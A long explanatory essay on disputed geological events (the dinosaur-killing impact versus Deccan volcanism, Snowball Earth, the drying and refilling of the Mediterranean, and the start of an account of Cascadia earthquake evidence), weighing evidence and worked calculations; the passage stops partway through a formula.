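On 17 July 2026, the University of British Columbia's *Researchers identify class of “oddball” meteorite that killed the dinosaurs* (2026) announced that the asteroid was probably a CO chondrite, a rare type of carbon-bearing meteorite. Irving's *A Rare, Distant Space Rock Killed The Dinosaurs* (2026) reports that the researchers compared nickel isotopes in boundary clay from five sites in Denmark, Spain and Italy with those in eleven meteorites. The 1980 team had found less nickel at Gubbio than a carbon-bearing asteroid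 should have left, and suggested that some had dissolved in the sea.

### Fossils that seemed to dwindle

Many palaeontologists accepted that something had hit the Earth but doubted that it had killed much, because species seemed to disappear gradually from the fossil record. In Montana, collectors had found hardly any dinosaur bones in the last three metres of rock below the boundary. *Extinction, Survivorship and Evolution of Planktic Foraminifera across the Cretaceous/Tertiary Boundary* (Keller 1988) reported that at El Kef in Tunisia, where the boundary beds are unusually thick, foraminifera began to die out 25 centimetres below the iridium layer. Keller (1995) added that, of the many studies of microscopic fossils there, only Smit's had recorded a single catastrophic extinction at the boundary.

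In 1982 Philip Signor and Jere Lipps explained how a sudden extinction could produce this pattern. Collectors almost never find the last member of a species. Suppose that a rare species turns up in one sample out of ten until it dies out exactly at the boundary. On average there will be nine empty samples above its last known fossil. If the samples are 10 centimetres apart, the species will seem to have died out about 90 centimetres below the boundary. A species that turns up in nine samples out of ten will seem to last almost to the boundary. Species that died out on the same day will therefore seem to have died out one after another, with the rare ones first.

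The Signor–Lipps effect can make a sudden extinction look gradual in the fossil record, but it doesn't prove that this extinction was sudden, and anyone could use it to explain away real evidence of decline. One test is to collect more fossils, which should turn up closer to the boundary if the extinction was sudden. The ammonite specialist Peter Ward had found none of these extinct relatives of the squid in the last several metres of Cretaceous rock at Zumaya in Spain, and thought they had died out early. After more searching there and along the coast in France, he found several species close to the boundary and changed his mind. Collectors in Montana have since found dinosaur fossils within a few tens of centimetres of the boundary.

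In 1988, at a second conference in Snowbird, the two sides agreed to settle two of their disputes with blind tests, which Ginsburg describes in *Results of Blind Tests to Resolve Controversies*. The first dispute was over Gubbio, where some analysts had reported high iridium well above and below the boundary clay. That pattern would fit a long series of eruptions better than an impact. The organisers chose 16 samples, including some from other places as placebos, ground them up and sent portions to six analysts without saying which was which. Ginsburg wrote that the results settled the dispute. Schulte and colleagues cite a long iridium record from Gubbio with no second anomaly, as expected from a single impact.

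The test at El Kef was less successful. *Blind Sample Test at el Kef* (Ginsburg, Smit and colleagues, 1997) records that Smit and Gerta Keller, who led the two sides, supervised the sampling together. Four other specialists then identified the foraminifera without knowing where each sample came from. All four found that some species disappeared below the boundary, which Keller took as support for a gradual decline. Smit combined their lists and pointed out that when a species disappeared too early in one specialist's samples, another specialist had usually found it nearer the boundary. *Not so blind El Kef test; reply* (Ginsburg, 1997) soon answered a complaint about the blindness of the test.

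Smit had the better argument, because a specialist is more likely to miss a rare species that is present than to find one that is absent. The main exception is a shell washed out of older rock into younger sediment, but this is more of a problem for supposed survivors above the boundary. A later, more thorough count at El Kef covered 67 species, of which 46 disappeared at the boundary, 6 disappeared in the 12 metres below it, and 15 may have survived.

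### The Deccan eruptions

Volcanic eruptions were a rival explanation for the extinctions. Around the time of the boundary, eruptions in western and central India built up the Deccan Traps, a pile of basalt lava roughly three kilometres thick in places. Carbon dioxide from the eruptions would have warmed the planet over thousands of years, and sulphur would have cooled it for shorter periods. In the mid-1990s William Glen, a historian of science who followed the dispute, reported that most earth scientists accepted at least one impact at the boundary but that many, especially palaeontologists, did not think it was the main cause of the extinctions.

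The best argument for the volcanoes comes from other extinctions. Keller (2014) found that four of the five great extinctions coincided with huge eruptions, whereas nobody has convincingly matched any except the end-Cretaceous one with a large impact. This disappointed the 1980 team, who had hoped that impacts might explain them all. But the Chicxulub asteroid was unusual, and it hit an unusually bad place, where the rocks included three to four kilometres of limestone and sulphur-bearing minerals, which the impact vaporised.

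Keller also argued that the Chicxulub impact came about 300,000 years before the extinctions. In north-eastern Mexico, thick beds of sandstone separate the lowest spherules from the iridium, and she thought the beds had taken a very long time to form. Schulte and colleagues replied that giant waves and underwater landslides had laid them down very quickly. No animals had settled on the sea floor while most of the sand piled up. The sandstone also contains shallow-water shells, and if the animals had lived where their shells now lie, sea level would have had to change by more than 500 metres implausibly fast. Argon dates published in 2013 placed the impact debris and the extinctions within about 32,000 years of each other.

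Dating the lava has been harder. Renne, Sprain and colleagues (2015) found that the eruptions changed character at about the time of the impact and that roughly 70 per cent of the lava came afterwards. They suggested that the two events might be connected, perhaps because the impact had disturbed the magma under India. *The eruptive tempo of Deccan volcanism in relation to the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary* (Sprain, Renne and colleagues, 2019) raised the later share to about 75 per cent. If these estimates are right, most of the lava erupted too late to have caused the extinctions.

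In November 2025 Vivek Kale and four colleagues in India published almost the opposite result. They estimated that about 70 per cent of the 1.5 million cubic kilometres of lava erupted in the 300,000 years before the boundary, according to their abstract, reproduced in Creisler's *Deccan volcanism contribution to K-Pg mass extinction (free pdf)* (2025). They studied more than eighty sections of the lava and used fossils and magnetic reversals to date each region separately. Earlier workers had matched distant flows by their chemistry, a method Kale's team considers unreliable. According to Sciency Thoughts' *Reassessing the contribution of the Deccan Traps volcanism to the End Cretaceous* (2025), the team concluded that the eruptions were the main cause of the extinctions and that the impact at most added one large burst of deaths.

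Even if Kale's volumes are right, the conclusion does not follow. The team estimated that the lava released 1,300 billion tonnes of sulphur before the boundary, more than the 100 to 500 billion tonnes that Schulte and colleagues attribute to the impact. But the impact released its sulphur within minutes, while the lava released an average of about 4 million tonnes a year over 300,000 years. At that rate, the lava would take more than 20,000 years to match even the lower figure for the impact. The eruptions came in bursts, so the rate was sometimes much higher. Schulte and colleagues allow up to half a billion tonnes a year, but even at that rate, reaching the lower figure would take two centuries. Rain washes sulphur out of the air within decades, so the volcanic sulphur could not have built up to the same level.

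The fossils are a more serious problem. The geology blogger suvratk (2026), in *Deccan Volcanism And Mass Extinction*, points out that Kale's paper does not analyse any. Studies of plankton, ammonites, clams and snails show no rise in extinctions during the last few hundred thousand years of the Cretaceous. There were signs of stress, such as dwarfed plankton, and the mammals of Montana changed noticeably about 200,000 years before the boundary. But if Kale's team is right that most of the lava came out during this period, life survived most of the Deccan eruptions without a mass extinction, which makes it harder to blame the eruptions for the one that followed.

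Kale's supporters can reply that the eruptions left ecosystems too weak to survive the asteroid. O’Connor, Jerrett and colleagues (2024) partly tested this in *Terrestrial evidence for volcanogenic sulfate-driven cooling event ~30 kyr before the Cretaceous–Paleogene*, using ancient peat from North Dakota and Colorado that spans the boundary. Soil bacteria adjust the fats in their membranes to the temperature, and traces of these fats survive in the peat. The team found that temperatures rose slowly, by about 3°C, over the last 100,000 years of the Cretaceous. About 30,000 years before the boundary, the temperature fell by 2 to 5°C, probably because of volcanic sulphur. It recovered within 10,000 years and then stayed at about 27°C until close to the boundary.

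The method has a calibration error of 4.7°C, about as large as the cooling itself, but the two sites are 750 kilometres apart and show the same fall and recovery in temperature. Roots and slow mixing in the peat would have made a short, severe cold spell look longer and milder, so the real cooling may have been sharper. The record also has a short gap just below the boundary. Kale's team disputes the age of the lavas that O'Connor and colleagues connect with the cooling. A different age might mean that another eruption was responsible, but it would not change the order of events in the peat. The cold spell ends well below the layer of iridium and shocked minerals, so the sulphur winter caused by the volcanoes was over long before the asteroid hit.

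The impact is now as well established as anything in geology. The evidence that it was the main cause of the extinctions is strong, but less conclusive. The eruptions certainly changed the climate. They may also have slowed the recovery, as Kale's team argues, since they continued for hundreds of thousands of years after the impact.

### How did the impact kill?

Scientists who agree that the asteroid caused the extinctions still disagree about how. The darkness proposed in 1980 is better supported than the idea that rock dust caused it. By 2010 Schulte and colleagues thought that the impact had produced too little very fine rock dust to cause a catastrophic winter by itself. They gave more weight to soot and to sulphur, which could have cooled the surface by up to 10°C for years or decades. In many places, fern spores dominate the layers just above the boundary, as they would if ferns had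 spread over ground where the forests had died. In New Zealand, a thin layer full of fungal spores lies beneath the fern spores, which suggests a period with a lot of dead matter to rot and very little light.

A 2023 study then revived fine dust as an explanation, attributing most of the darkness to it. However, Lopatka's *The dust that may have killed the dinosaurs* reports an outside researcher's point that some earlier work had found soot more important.

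The same dust may first have killed by heat. Friction heated the spherules as they fell back through the upper atmosphere, and they radiated that heat towards the ground. Schulte and colleagues had cited models in which the heat could injure plants and animals but not ignite wood. In July 2026 Brandon Johnson of Purdue University and his colleagues added a blanket of fine dust to the calculation. The dust trapped heat that would otherwise have escaped to space, making the surface heating 3.5 times as intense, according to AGU's *Chicxulub impact dust set the dinosaurs’ world on fire* (2026). By their figures, forests would have caught fire around the world, and most exposed land animals could have died within an hour or two. Animals in burrows or under water would have been more likely to survive.

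If Johnson's team is right, starvation in the dark killed mainly the animals that had survived the fire. But the best evidence of fires at the boundary comes from North America, fairly close to the crater. Alfio Alessandro Chiarenza, a palaeontologist who did not take part in the study, said geologists had not yet found traces of fires all over the world but might one day.

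## How well have the frozen Earth and the dried-up Mediterranean held up?

Unlike an asteroid impact, a global freeze or the drying of a sea can be partial, and geologists now accept part of each hypothesis. They agree that ice sheets met the sea in the tropics more than 600 million years ago, but not on whether the whole ocean froze over or some water stayed open at the equator. They also agree that about 6 million years ago the Mediterranean became so salty that it left a layer of salt kilometres thick in places. They still dispute how far the sea fell and whether a giant flood refilled it.

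### Glaciers near the equator

Glaciers leave a jumble of boulders, sand and mud, and icebergs drop stones into the fine mud of the sea floor. By the 1930s geologists had found such deposits from the late Precambrian in many parts of the world. Brian Harland, a Cambridge geologist, argued in 1964 that some of them had formed in the tropics. He and Martin Rudwick presented the idea to a wider public in an article that year.

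Harland relied on the magnetism of the rocks. As mud settles, its magnetic grains line up with the Earth's magnetic field, which is level at the equator and steeper towards the poles. The angle of dip, I, depends on the latitude, λ:

tan I = 2 tan λ

Grains that settled at a latitude of 70° should dip at about 80°, and grains that settled at 20° should dip at about 36°.

There were two reasonable objections. Heat or chemical change can remagnetise a rock long after it forms, and the dip of its magnetism then gives the wrong latitude. Continents also drift, so each might have had its ice age at a different time, as it passed near a pole. In the 1980s Joseph Kirschvink, a geologist at the California Institute of Technology, and two colleagues answered the first objection for a glacial formation in South Australia. They sampled layers that had slumped into folds while the sediment was still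 soft. The magnetic directions bent with the folds, so the magnetism must predate the slump, and its shallow dip showed that the sediment had settled near the equator. The second objection remained until geologists could date the deposits.

### A runaway freeze

In 1969 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko described how ice could spread so far. Ice reflects more sunlight than water or bare ground does, so when it spreads, the planet absorbs less heat, cools and grows more ice. Usually the ice stops at a new edge. But a degree of latitude covers more area and receives stronger sunlight nearer the equator, so each further degree of ice reduces the heat the planet absorbs by more than the last. *Evolution and Observable Properties of Rocky Planet Atmospheres*, a recent review, puts the threshold for a planet like the Earth at about 30° latitude, beyond which the ice can keep spreading towards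 the equator.

A simple energy balance shows how much difference the ice makes. A planet warms or cools until it radiates as much energy as it absorbs, which gives it an effective temperature of

T = [S(1 − α) / 4σ]^(1/4)

Here S is the strength of sunlight, α is the fraction that the planet reflects, and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. The 4 appears because a sphere has four times the area of the disc of sunlight that it intercepts. The Sun was then about 6 per cent dimmer than now, so S was about 1,279 watts per square metre. A planet that reflects 30 per cent of its sunlight, as the Earth does today, would have an effective temperature of

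T = [1,279 × 0.7 / (4 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸)]^(1/4) ≈ 251 K

If ice raised the reflectivity to 60 per cent, the 0.7 would become 0.4 and the temperature would fall to about 218 K.

Greenhouse gases today keep the surface about 33°C warmer than the effective temperature. With the same amount of warming, the surface would average about 11°C in the first case and −22°C in the second. The frozen planet would be colder than that, because water vapour causes much of the greenhouse warming and very cold air holds almost none.

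The ice lowers the temperature by 33 degrees, and the dimmer Sun by only about 4. The dim Sun also can't explain why the freeze began when it did. *Impact-induced initiation of Snowball Earth*, a modelling study, points out that extra carbon dioxide probably made up for the weaker sunlight, and that the Earth had earlier gone a billion years without an ice age, when the Sun was even dimmer.

Budyko's runaway freezing gave Harland a mechanism but also gave sceptics a new argument. An ice-covered planet under a dim Sun should stay frozen, because the ice reflects so much of the sunlight. Since the Earth is not frozen now, it seemed that it could never have frozen completely.

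### The way out

James Walker, Paul Hays and James Kasting found a way for a frozen Earth to thaw in 1981, while studying why the Earth's climate has stayed fairly steady. Volcanoes add carbon dioxide to the air. Rain normally removes it by dissolving the gas, which then reacts with rock. On a frozen planet there would be no rain, but volcanoes would keep erupting. Walker and his colleagues calculated that even at the present rate, volcanoes would supply one bar of carbon dioxide, roughly the pressure of today's entire atmosphere, in 20 million years. The greenhouse effect would melt the ice well before then.

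Kirschvink combined the tropical glaciers, the runaway freezing and the volcanic escape in a short chapter in 1992 and called the result "snowball Earth". He could also explain why thick layers of iron-rich rock, which had been absent for more than a billion years, reappear among the glacial deposits. Under the ice, the ocean would lose its oxygen and dissolved iron would build up, then turn to rust when oxygen returned.

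Later estimates of the carbon dioxide needed range from 1 to 10 per cent of the atmosphere, according to *Snowball Earth climate dynamics and Cryogenian geology-geobiology* (Hoffman, Abbot and colleagues, 2017). At Walker's rate, volcanoes would supply this in 200,000 to 2 million years if the ocean and sea floor absorbed none of it. Hoffman and colleagues find that the Earth was too warm in these glaciations for carbon dioxide to freeze at the poles, as it does on Mars, instead of building up in the air. They are less sure about an earlier glaciation some 2.4 billion years ago.

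Once open water appeared in the tropics, the runaway would work in reverse. The dark ocean would absorb sunlight, and the sea ice could retreat to the poles in about 2,000 years. The carbon dioxide would remain, so the planet would go from extreme cold to extreme heat.

In 1998 Paul Hoffman of Harvard and three colleagues used this sequence to explain why a layer of carbonate rock, such as limestone or dolostone, lies directly on top of the glacial deposits in Namibia. Similar "cap carbonates" lie on glacial deposits of the same age around the world. They seem out of place because carbonate usually forms in warm water. In a hot, wet climate full of carbon dioxide, rain would dissolve rock very quickly, and rivers would carry the dissolved material to the sea, where it would settle as carbonate.

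Hoffman's team also found an unusually low share of the heavier isotope of carbon in the rocks and inferred that life in the surface ocean had almost stopped. This evidence is weaker because, on three continents, a large drop in the heavier isotope appears in rocks below the glacial deposits of the second freeze, so the ice can't have caused all of the drop.

### What the dates showed

The snowball hypothesis predicts that each glaciation lasted millions of years and ended everywhere at nearly the same time. If separate ice ages on drifting continents left the deposits instead, the glaciations should have ended at many different times. Nobody could choose between these predictions in 1992, because none of the deposits was directly dated until 2004.

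Geologists have since dated volcanic ash by the decay of uranium to lead in zircon crystals, and mud rich in organic matter by the decay of rhenium to osmium. The first of the two glaciations, the Sturtian, began in the Yukon between 717.5 and 716.3 million years ago, when the area lay at about 21° north. Dates from Australia, Canada and Mongolia put its end at about 659 million years ago. The second, the Marinoan, ended 635.2 million years ago in both Namibia and southern China, and an Australian date is only about a million years older. These dates could easily have contradicted the snowball hypothesis, but they supported it and made it very hard to argue that different regions had separate ice ages.

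The start of the Marinoan was much less certain until Tasistro-Hart, Macdonald and colleagues (2025) dated ash from just below the first sign of grounded ice at one site in Namibia (*Four-million-year Marinoan snowball shows multiple routes to deglaciation*). The ash was 638.9 million years old, so this glaciation lasted only about 4 million years, compared with about 56 million for the Sturtian.

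The Marinoan's four million years is fairly close to the simple estimate of how long carbon dioxide would take to build up, but the Sturtian's 56 million is far too long. Something must have removed the gas during the Sturtian, and Hoffman and colleagues suggest that it reacted with rock on the sea floor. The Marinoan ice may also have darkened, so that it took less carbon dioxide to melt it. Geologists can explain why the ice melted, but they can't predict how long it took for that to happen.

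### Was there open water at the equator?

The main rival is a "soft" snowball, in which ice covered most of the planet but a belt of tropical ocean stayed open. Some climate models produce a stable belt. Its light and open water would make it easier to explain how algae and early animals survived. A soft snowball also fits glacial deposits in Svalbard and Oman, where repeated layers look as if the ice advanced and retreated with regular changes in the Earth's orbit, as the ice sheets of the last few million years did. A fully frozen planet has very little snowfall, so its ice should respond much less to these changes.

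Tasistro-Hart and colleagues looked for that response in Namibia. They traced more than 400 contacts between rock layers on drone photographs to estimate how far the grounding line, where a glacier lifts off the sea floor and begins to float, had moved up and down. If the ice had followed the orbital cycles, the grounding line should have moved by dozens or hundreds of metres. Their best estimate was 6 metres, with a likely range of 3 to 20. This favours a hard freeze, but the contacts cover only 750 metres of rock at one site.

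Carbon dioxide levels are also hard to explain under the soft version. Hoffman and colleagues put the level at the end of the Marinoan at about a hundred times today's, but rain would still have fallen around an open tropical ocean and removed the gas. They describe how life could have survived a hard freeze, too. In their models the equator becomes a desert, where dust collects on the ice and darkens it, melting pools in which microbes could have lived.

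*Extremely cold ocean temperatures in iron formation brine pools of snowball Earth*, a chemical study of the iron-rich rocks, gives a water temperature of about −15°C and finds that the water was roughly four times as salty as the modern ocean. But the water may have been in local pools of brine, which could form beside ice in either version, so evidence of extreme cold does not necessarily favor one over the other.

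Geologists have established that ice reached sea level in the tropics during two long glaciations, each of which ended at about the same time around the world. The runaway and the volcanic escape explain this better than any other proposal. A completely frozen ocean seems more likely than one with an open belt of water, but specialists still consider both possible, as *Experimental snowball earth viscosity drives the evolution of motile multicellularity* does. They are least sure what started the first freeze. Huge eruptions in what is now northern Canada began at almost the same time, and fresh lava in the tropics would have absorbed a lot of carbon dioxide as it weathered.

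### Salt beneath the Mediterranean

By the 1960s, echoes from beneath the deep Mediterranean had revealed domes that looked like salt rising through softer sediment, and a hard layer that geologists called the M reflector. In 1970 William Ryan, an American marine geologist, and Kenneth Hsü, a geologist based in Zürich, led an expedition on the drilling ship *Glomar Challenger* to find out what the domes and the layer were. Maria Bianca Cita of Milan studied the microscopic fossils.

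Several of the cores contained sediment that seemed to have formed in shallow water or even on dry land. South-east of the Balearic Islands, more than three kilometres below sea level, the drill brought up nodules of anhydrite, a calcium sulphate mineral, much like those that grow today in the tidal flats of the Persian Gulf. Nearby mud contained kinds of algae that live on a sunlit bottom or on plants. West of Sardinia, the drill found rock salt and a layer with a crack like those in drying mud.

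A subtler clue came from bromine, which mostly stays in the water as salt crystallises, so its concentration rises as a brine shrinks. Losing a centimetre or two of salt would hardly change the concentration in a deep brine, but in the core from west of Sardinia, the bromine content varied greatly between samples only 1.5 centimetres apart, as it might in a shallow salt lake.

The mud directly above these deposits contained fossils of ordinary deep-sea life. Hsü, Ryan and Cita concluded that the Mediterranean had lost its connection with the Atlantic and dried up, and that the ocean had later flooded back in. Geologists call the whole episode, from about 5.97 to 5.33 million years ago, the Messinian salinity crisis.

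The Soviet geologist I. S. Chumakov read about the results in a newspaper and realised that they explained a gorge he had found under the Nile. The river had once cut more than 100 metres into granite some 1,200 kilometres from the present coast, and the sea had later filled the gorge with sediment. A river can cut down only towards the level of the water it flows into, so Chumakov suggested that the Mediterranean had fallen by 1 to 1.5 kilometres. Drilling in the 1950s had already found a similar buried valley under the Rhône, containing more than a kilometre of marine sediment.

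There were three ways to explain the salt, depending on the depth of the basin and of the water in it.

| Model | Sea floor when the salt formed | Water | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep basin, deep water | Kilometres down | Deep brine, near ocean level | Signs of shallow water in the cores |
| Shallow basin, shallow water | A few hundred metres down, sinking later | Shallow, near ocean level | Deep erosion around the edges |
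| Deep basin, shallow water | Kilometres down | Lakes and salt flats far below ocean level | The amount of salt |

When more than 170 people met in Utrecht in 1973 to discuss the crisis, most found a shallow basin more reasonable than a deep one. But oil companies had traced an eroded surface under the Gulf of Lions, off southern France, to 3.5 kilometres below sea level. In places, erosion had removed a kilometre of older sediment, which it could not have done at the edge of a basin only 200 to 500 metres deep. The shallow-basin hypothesis gradually lost support, and geologists have since argued mostly about how much water the deep basin held.

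### How much salt is in a sea?

A cubic metre of seawater contains about 35 kilograms of salt, and a cubic metre of rock salt weighs about 2,170 kilograms. If 1,500 metres of seawater, about the average depth of the Mediterranean, dries up once, it leaves

1,500 m × 35 / 2,170 ≈ 24 m

of salt. The deposit is up to 3 kilometres thick, and Andreetto (2021) gives its volume as about a million cubic kilometres. The modern Mediterranean covers about 2.5 million square kilometres, so drying it once would leave about 60,000 cubic kilometres. The deposit therefore needs the salt from at least sixteen Mediterraneans.

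The salt could have built up as the Mediterranean dried and refilled sixteen times, but a simpler possibility is that it built up while the sea stayed full. Today, salty water flows out through the Strait of Gibraltar beneath the Atlantic water flowing in. If the strait became too shallow for the outflow, Atlantic water could keep entering to replace what evaporated, and all its salt would stay behind and pile up on the bottom.

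The rates are plausible too. Most of the salt may have formed within 50,000 years, which would take an average inflow of about 39,000 cubic metres a second. Evaporation could easily have removed that much water. *Kilometric sea level changes during the Messinian salinity crisis* (García-Castellanos, Heida and colleagues, 2025) gives estimates that the Mediterranean then lost 57,000 to 68,000 cubic metres a second more by evaporation than it gained from rain and rivers.

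Thick salt is therefore poor evidence that the sea dried up, although it helped to inspire the idea. But by the same figures, the sea would have fallen quickly if the inflow had stopped. Losing 60,000 cubic metres a second, a sea of 3.75 million cubic kilometres would empty in about 2,000 years, or somewhat longer in practice because a smaller sea has less surface to evaporate from. Giovanni Aloisi, a geochemist at the French research centre CNRS, told CNRS News that the loss of the Atlantic connection mattered more than the slightly warmer climate of the time.

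### How far did the sea fall?

In 2024 Aloisi and his colleagues found a way to tell salt that formed in a full sea from salt that formed in a shrinking one. Chlorine has two stable isotopes, and rock salt crystals take up a slightly higher proportion of the heavier one than the surrounding brine contains. Water flowing in from the Atlantic replaces what the crystals remove. When the inflow is too small to do this, the brine and the salt that forms from it become poorer in the heavier isotope.

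*The Messinian salinity crisis*, a summary by OGS, an Italian oceanographic institute whose scientists took part in the research, reports that the salt formed in two phases. Aloisi's team concluded that the first phase occurred in the eastern Mediterranean while the sea was still full. In the second, salt formed throughout the Mediterranean as the water dropped by about 1.7 to 2.1 kilometres in the east and 0.85 kilometres in the west, in less than 10,000 years. CNRS published an estimate that the sea lost about 70 per cent of its water. If this two-phase account is right, the deep-water model explains the earlier salt and Hsü's model explains much of the later salt, although deep pools of brine remained.

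Brine lakes on the floor of the eastern Mediterranean also suggest extreme evaporation. They formed when water dissolved bischofite, a magnesium salt that crystallises only after seawater has shrunk to less than 1 per cent of its original volume, according to *The discovery of Lake Hephaestus, the youngest athalassohaline deep-sea formation on Earth*. This is good evidence of how concentrated the last brine became, but not of how much remained.

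The strongest sceptics are Roveri, Lugli and Manzi (2024), in *The Desiccation and Catastrophic Refilling of the Mediterranean*. They argue that none of the deep deposits unquestionably formed in the open air, and that underwater landslides and currents of dense brine could have cut many of the canyons that others attribute to rivers. They cite recent estimates that sea level fell by at most 600 to 800 metres, and think the Mediterranean may never have dried out.

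They have a better case for the period after the salt formed, from about 5.55 to 5.33 million years ago, when brackish water filled the basin. Fossils and gypsum from that time have nearly the same ratio of strontium isotopes across the Mediterranean. Separate lakes, each fed by its own rivers, would probably have had different ratios. Roveri and colleagues picture a single large sea like the modern Black Sea, with fresher water on top, Atlantic water below and perhaps old brine at the bottom.

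The brackish deposits are hard to explain with a single sea level. Some that seem to have formed in shallow water lie as much as 2,600 metres down, while others near Málaga are up to 100 metres above the present sea. García-Castellanos and colleagues used a computer model to test whether both low and high water levels were possible. The Paratethys, a group of large lakes, lay north-east of the Mediterranean, where the Black and Caspian seas are now. When the Mediterranean fell, rivers draining these lakes cut their outlets deeper. The lakes shrank, so less water evaporated from them and more flowed into the Mediterranean.

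The shape of the two basins made this effect much larger. The Paratethys was broad and shallow, so lowering it by 100 metres exposed about 700,000 square kilometres. The Mediterranean had to gain the same area before evaporation balanced the inflow again, and its steep sides meant a rise of more than a kilometre. In the model, the water in the western basin starts almost 1,800 metres below today's sea level, and the Mediterranean rises to about 220 metres below today's level in the last wet period. Changes in rainfall alone move the level by no more than 600 metres.

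This shows that the high and low deposits need not contradict each other, but not that the sea actually rose in this way. The hardness of the rock at the outlets is very uncertain, and the team chose a value partly to match the amount of sediment in the basin. They also had to guess the depth of the ridge between the eastern and western Mediterranean. If the model is right, the ridges between the basins should show tens or hundreds of metres of erosion where one spilled into the next, which geologists can check.

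The salt, the narrow connection with the Atlantic and the brackish phase are well established. A fall in sea level of a kilometre or more at the peak of the crisis now looks likely, because the chlorine evidence agrees with the eroded surfaces and doesn't depend on how those surfaces are interpreted. The claim that the Mediterranean dried out completely, leaving salt flats from Spain to Israel, goes well beyond this evidence.

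### Did a giant flood refill it?

Normal seawater returned to the Mediterranean 5.33 million years ago, at the start of the Zanclean age. Supporters of a "Zanclean megaflood" think the Atlantic broke through at Gibraltar, filled the western basin and then poured over a ridge near Sicily into the eastern one. Estimates of the peak flow range from 68 to 100 million cubic metres a second, three to five times that of the largest Missoula flood. The refilling would have taken between 2 and 16 years.

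The main evidence at Gibraltar is a buried channel about 390 kilometres long, which nobody has dated well. Roveri and colleagues think ordinary sea currents could have cut it over a much longer time. They argue that the strait was open while the salt was forming, because the salt needed an inflow and the other known straits to the Atlantic had closed by about 6.8 million years ago. This is a strong argument, but it doesn't show that the strait stayed open for the next 200,000 years.

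Sicily has the best evidence for a flood. *Land-to-sea indicators of the Zanclean megaflood* (Micallef, Barreca and colleagues, December 2024) describes more than 300 ridges in the island's south-east, on average 640 metres long and 40 metres high. Most run north-east, the direction the flood should have taken, and many have the streamlined tops that fast water leaves. Offshore, a buried channel up to 20 kilometres wide leads from the ridges towards Noto Canyon, which cuts into a three-kilometre-high underwater cliff. A flow model gave speeds of up to 32 metres a second.

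Many of the ridges have a layer of broken rock on top, and its age is disputed. Micallef and colleagues say it lies between rocks from the salinity crisis and the Trubi limestone, the first deep-sea deposit after the crisis. In their earlier review, Roveri and colleagues reported that broken rock they examined from the same plateau was itself Trubi limestone. If so, the layer must have formed after the Trubi had hardened, much too late for the flood. Micallef's team reports pieces of other, older rocks in the layer, and microscopic fossils from the very beginning of the Zanclean in the limestone above it. They add that this limestone is visible in only a few places. Independent geologists could probably settle the matter by collecting the pieces and identifying their fossils.

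There is a similar dispute over about 1,500 cubic kilometres of jumbled sediment buried beyond the canyon. *Evidence of the Zanclean megaflood in the eastern Mediterranean Basin* attributes it to the flood. Roveri and colleagues think it may be ordinary layers of gypsum and shale, because sound travels through similar layers elsewhere at the same speed. Because the speed of sound fits both explanations, it can't settle the dispute, but drilling a borehole could.

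In *Noto Canyon, Sicily*, presented at a conference in May 2026, Haimerl, Hübscher and colleagues reported a curved cliff buried at the foot of the canyon. They interpret it as the largest fossil waterfall yet found and infer that the eastern Mediterranean stood about 2,200 metres below its normal level. This is close to Aloisi's figure for the peak of the crisis, but the waterfall would have formed more than 200,000 years later. In the model by García-Castellanos and colleagues, the water in the eastern basin was less than a kilometre below its normal level by then, and they acknowledge that this conflicts with a flood origin for the deep canyon. So even researchers who accept the flood disagree about how far the water fell. The estimates are also not fully independent, because Micallef and Hübscher worked on both Sicilian studies and García-Castellanos worked on the first.

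The flood hypothesis can also be tested against the mud laid down after the sea returned. *Transient oxygenation of the Mediterranean after the Zanclean megaflood* examines a layer in the eastern Mediterranean that is rich in organic matter and took unusually long to form. A co-author's summary, *Detected the oxigenation caused by the megaflood that refilled the Mediterranean* (2025), describes a brief surge of oxygen followed by a long period without it. A flood could explain this order, because violent mixing would first carry oxygen down, and heavy, salty water from the west would then settle in the eastern basin and cut off the supply.

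Roveri and colleagues expect the reverse. In their account, Atlantic water gradually replaced the brackish surface layer, the deep water stayed without oxygen for a time, and stronger currents then brought oxygen down. The early surge therefore favours a flood, though a securely dated flood deposit would be more direct evidence.

A sudden change in the fossils cannot show how quickly the Mediterranean refilled, because the sediments can rarely separate events less than several thousand years apart. A refilling that took sixteen years would look the same as one that took a thousand. A large, rapid refilling is the better explanation at present, mainly because of the Sicilian ridges and the order of events in the mud. But the evidence is much weaker than for the Missoula floods, where geologists could walk over the gravel bars and trace the water to a particular lake.

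## How was an unrecorded earthquake in Cascadia discovered and dated?

In the 1980s geologists in the Pacific Northwest began a dispute about great earthquakes, meaning those of magnitude 8 or more. It was more urgent than the disputes over the Missoula floods and the Chicxulub impact because such an earthquake could happen again. From northern California to British Columbia, a slab of ocean floor called the Juan de Fuca plate slides beneath North America at 3 to 4 centimetres a year. Boundaries of this kind, called subduction zones, produce the largest earthquakes on Earth. The Cascadia subduction zone is about 1,000 kilometres long, but nobody had recorded a great earthquake on it.

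### A quiet plate boundary

Local written history is short. Spanish and British ships explored the coast in the 1770s, and settlers did not arrive in large numbers until the 1850s. Seismologists had also found the fault strangely quiet, and as late as 1997 had never recorded an earthquake of even magnitude 5 on it, according to the University of Washington's *Tree-ring study enables researchers to link massive American earthquake to Japanese tsunami* (1997).

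Hyndman and Wang (1993) list three possible explanations for the lack of any recorded great earthquake in Cascadia. The plates might have stopped converging, they might be sliding past each other smoothly, or they might be locked together, with the last great earthquake having happened before the region had written records. Engineers could safely estimate the danger from recorded earthquakes in the first two cases, but in the third their estimates would be far too low.

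By 1984 few geologists doubted that the plates were converging, since young sediments at the foot of the continental slope were crumpled. Davis, Coombs and colleagues (1984), in *Juan de Fuca/North American Plate Convergence*, a report for the owner of an unfinished nuclear plant in western Washington, made the best case that the plates were slipping past each other smoothly. They noted that the boundary lacked small earthquakes as well as large ones, and that the Juan de Fuca plate was unusually young and probably hot, which might stop it from sticking. Seventy years of surveys also showed the coasts of Washington and Oregon tilting inland. The coast of the Japanese island of Shikoku, above a fault that broke in 1854 and 1946, had instead tilted towards the sea between earthquakes.

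The tilt was a good argument at the time, but geologists now think the locked part of the fault ends beneath the continental shelf. A locked fault raises the ground most above the lower edge of its locked part, and less farther inland, so the coast should tilt inland.

### The comparison with other subduction zones

The opposite case came from Thomas Heaton of the US Geological Survey and Hiroo Kanamori of the California Institute of Technology. Heaton and Kanamori (1984), in *Seismic Potential Associated with Subduction in the Northwestern United States*, compared Cascadia with subduction zones around the world. Kanamori and Larry Ruff had earlier fitted a formula to the largest known earthquake in each zone:

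M = 7.96 − 0.00889T + 0.134V

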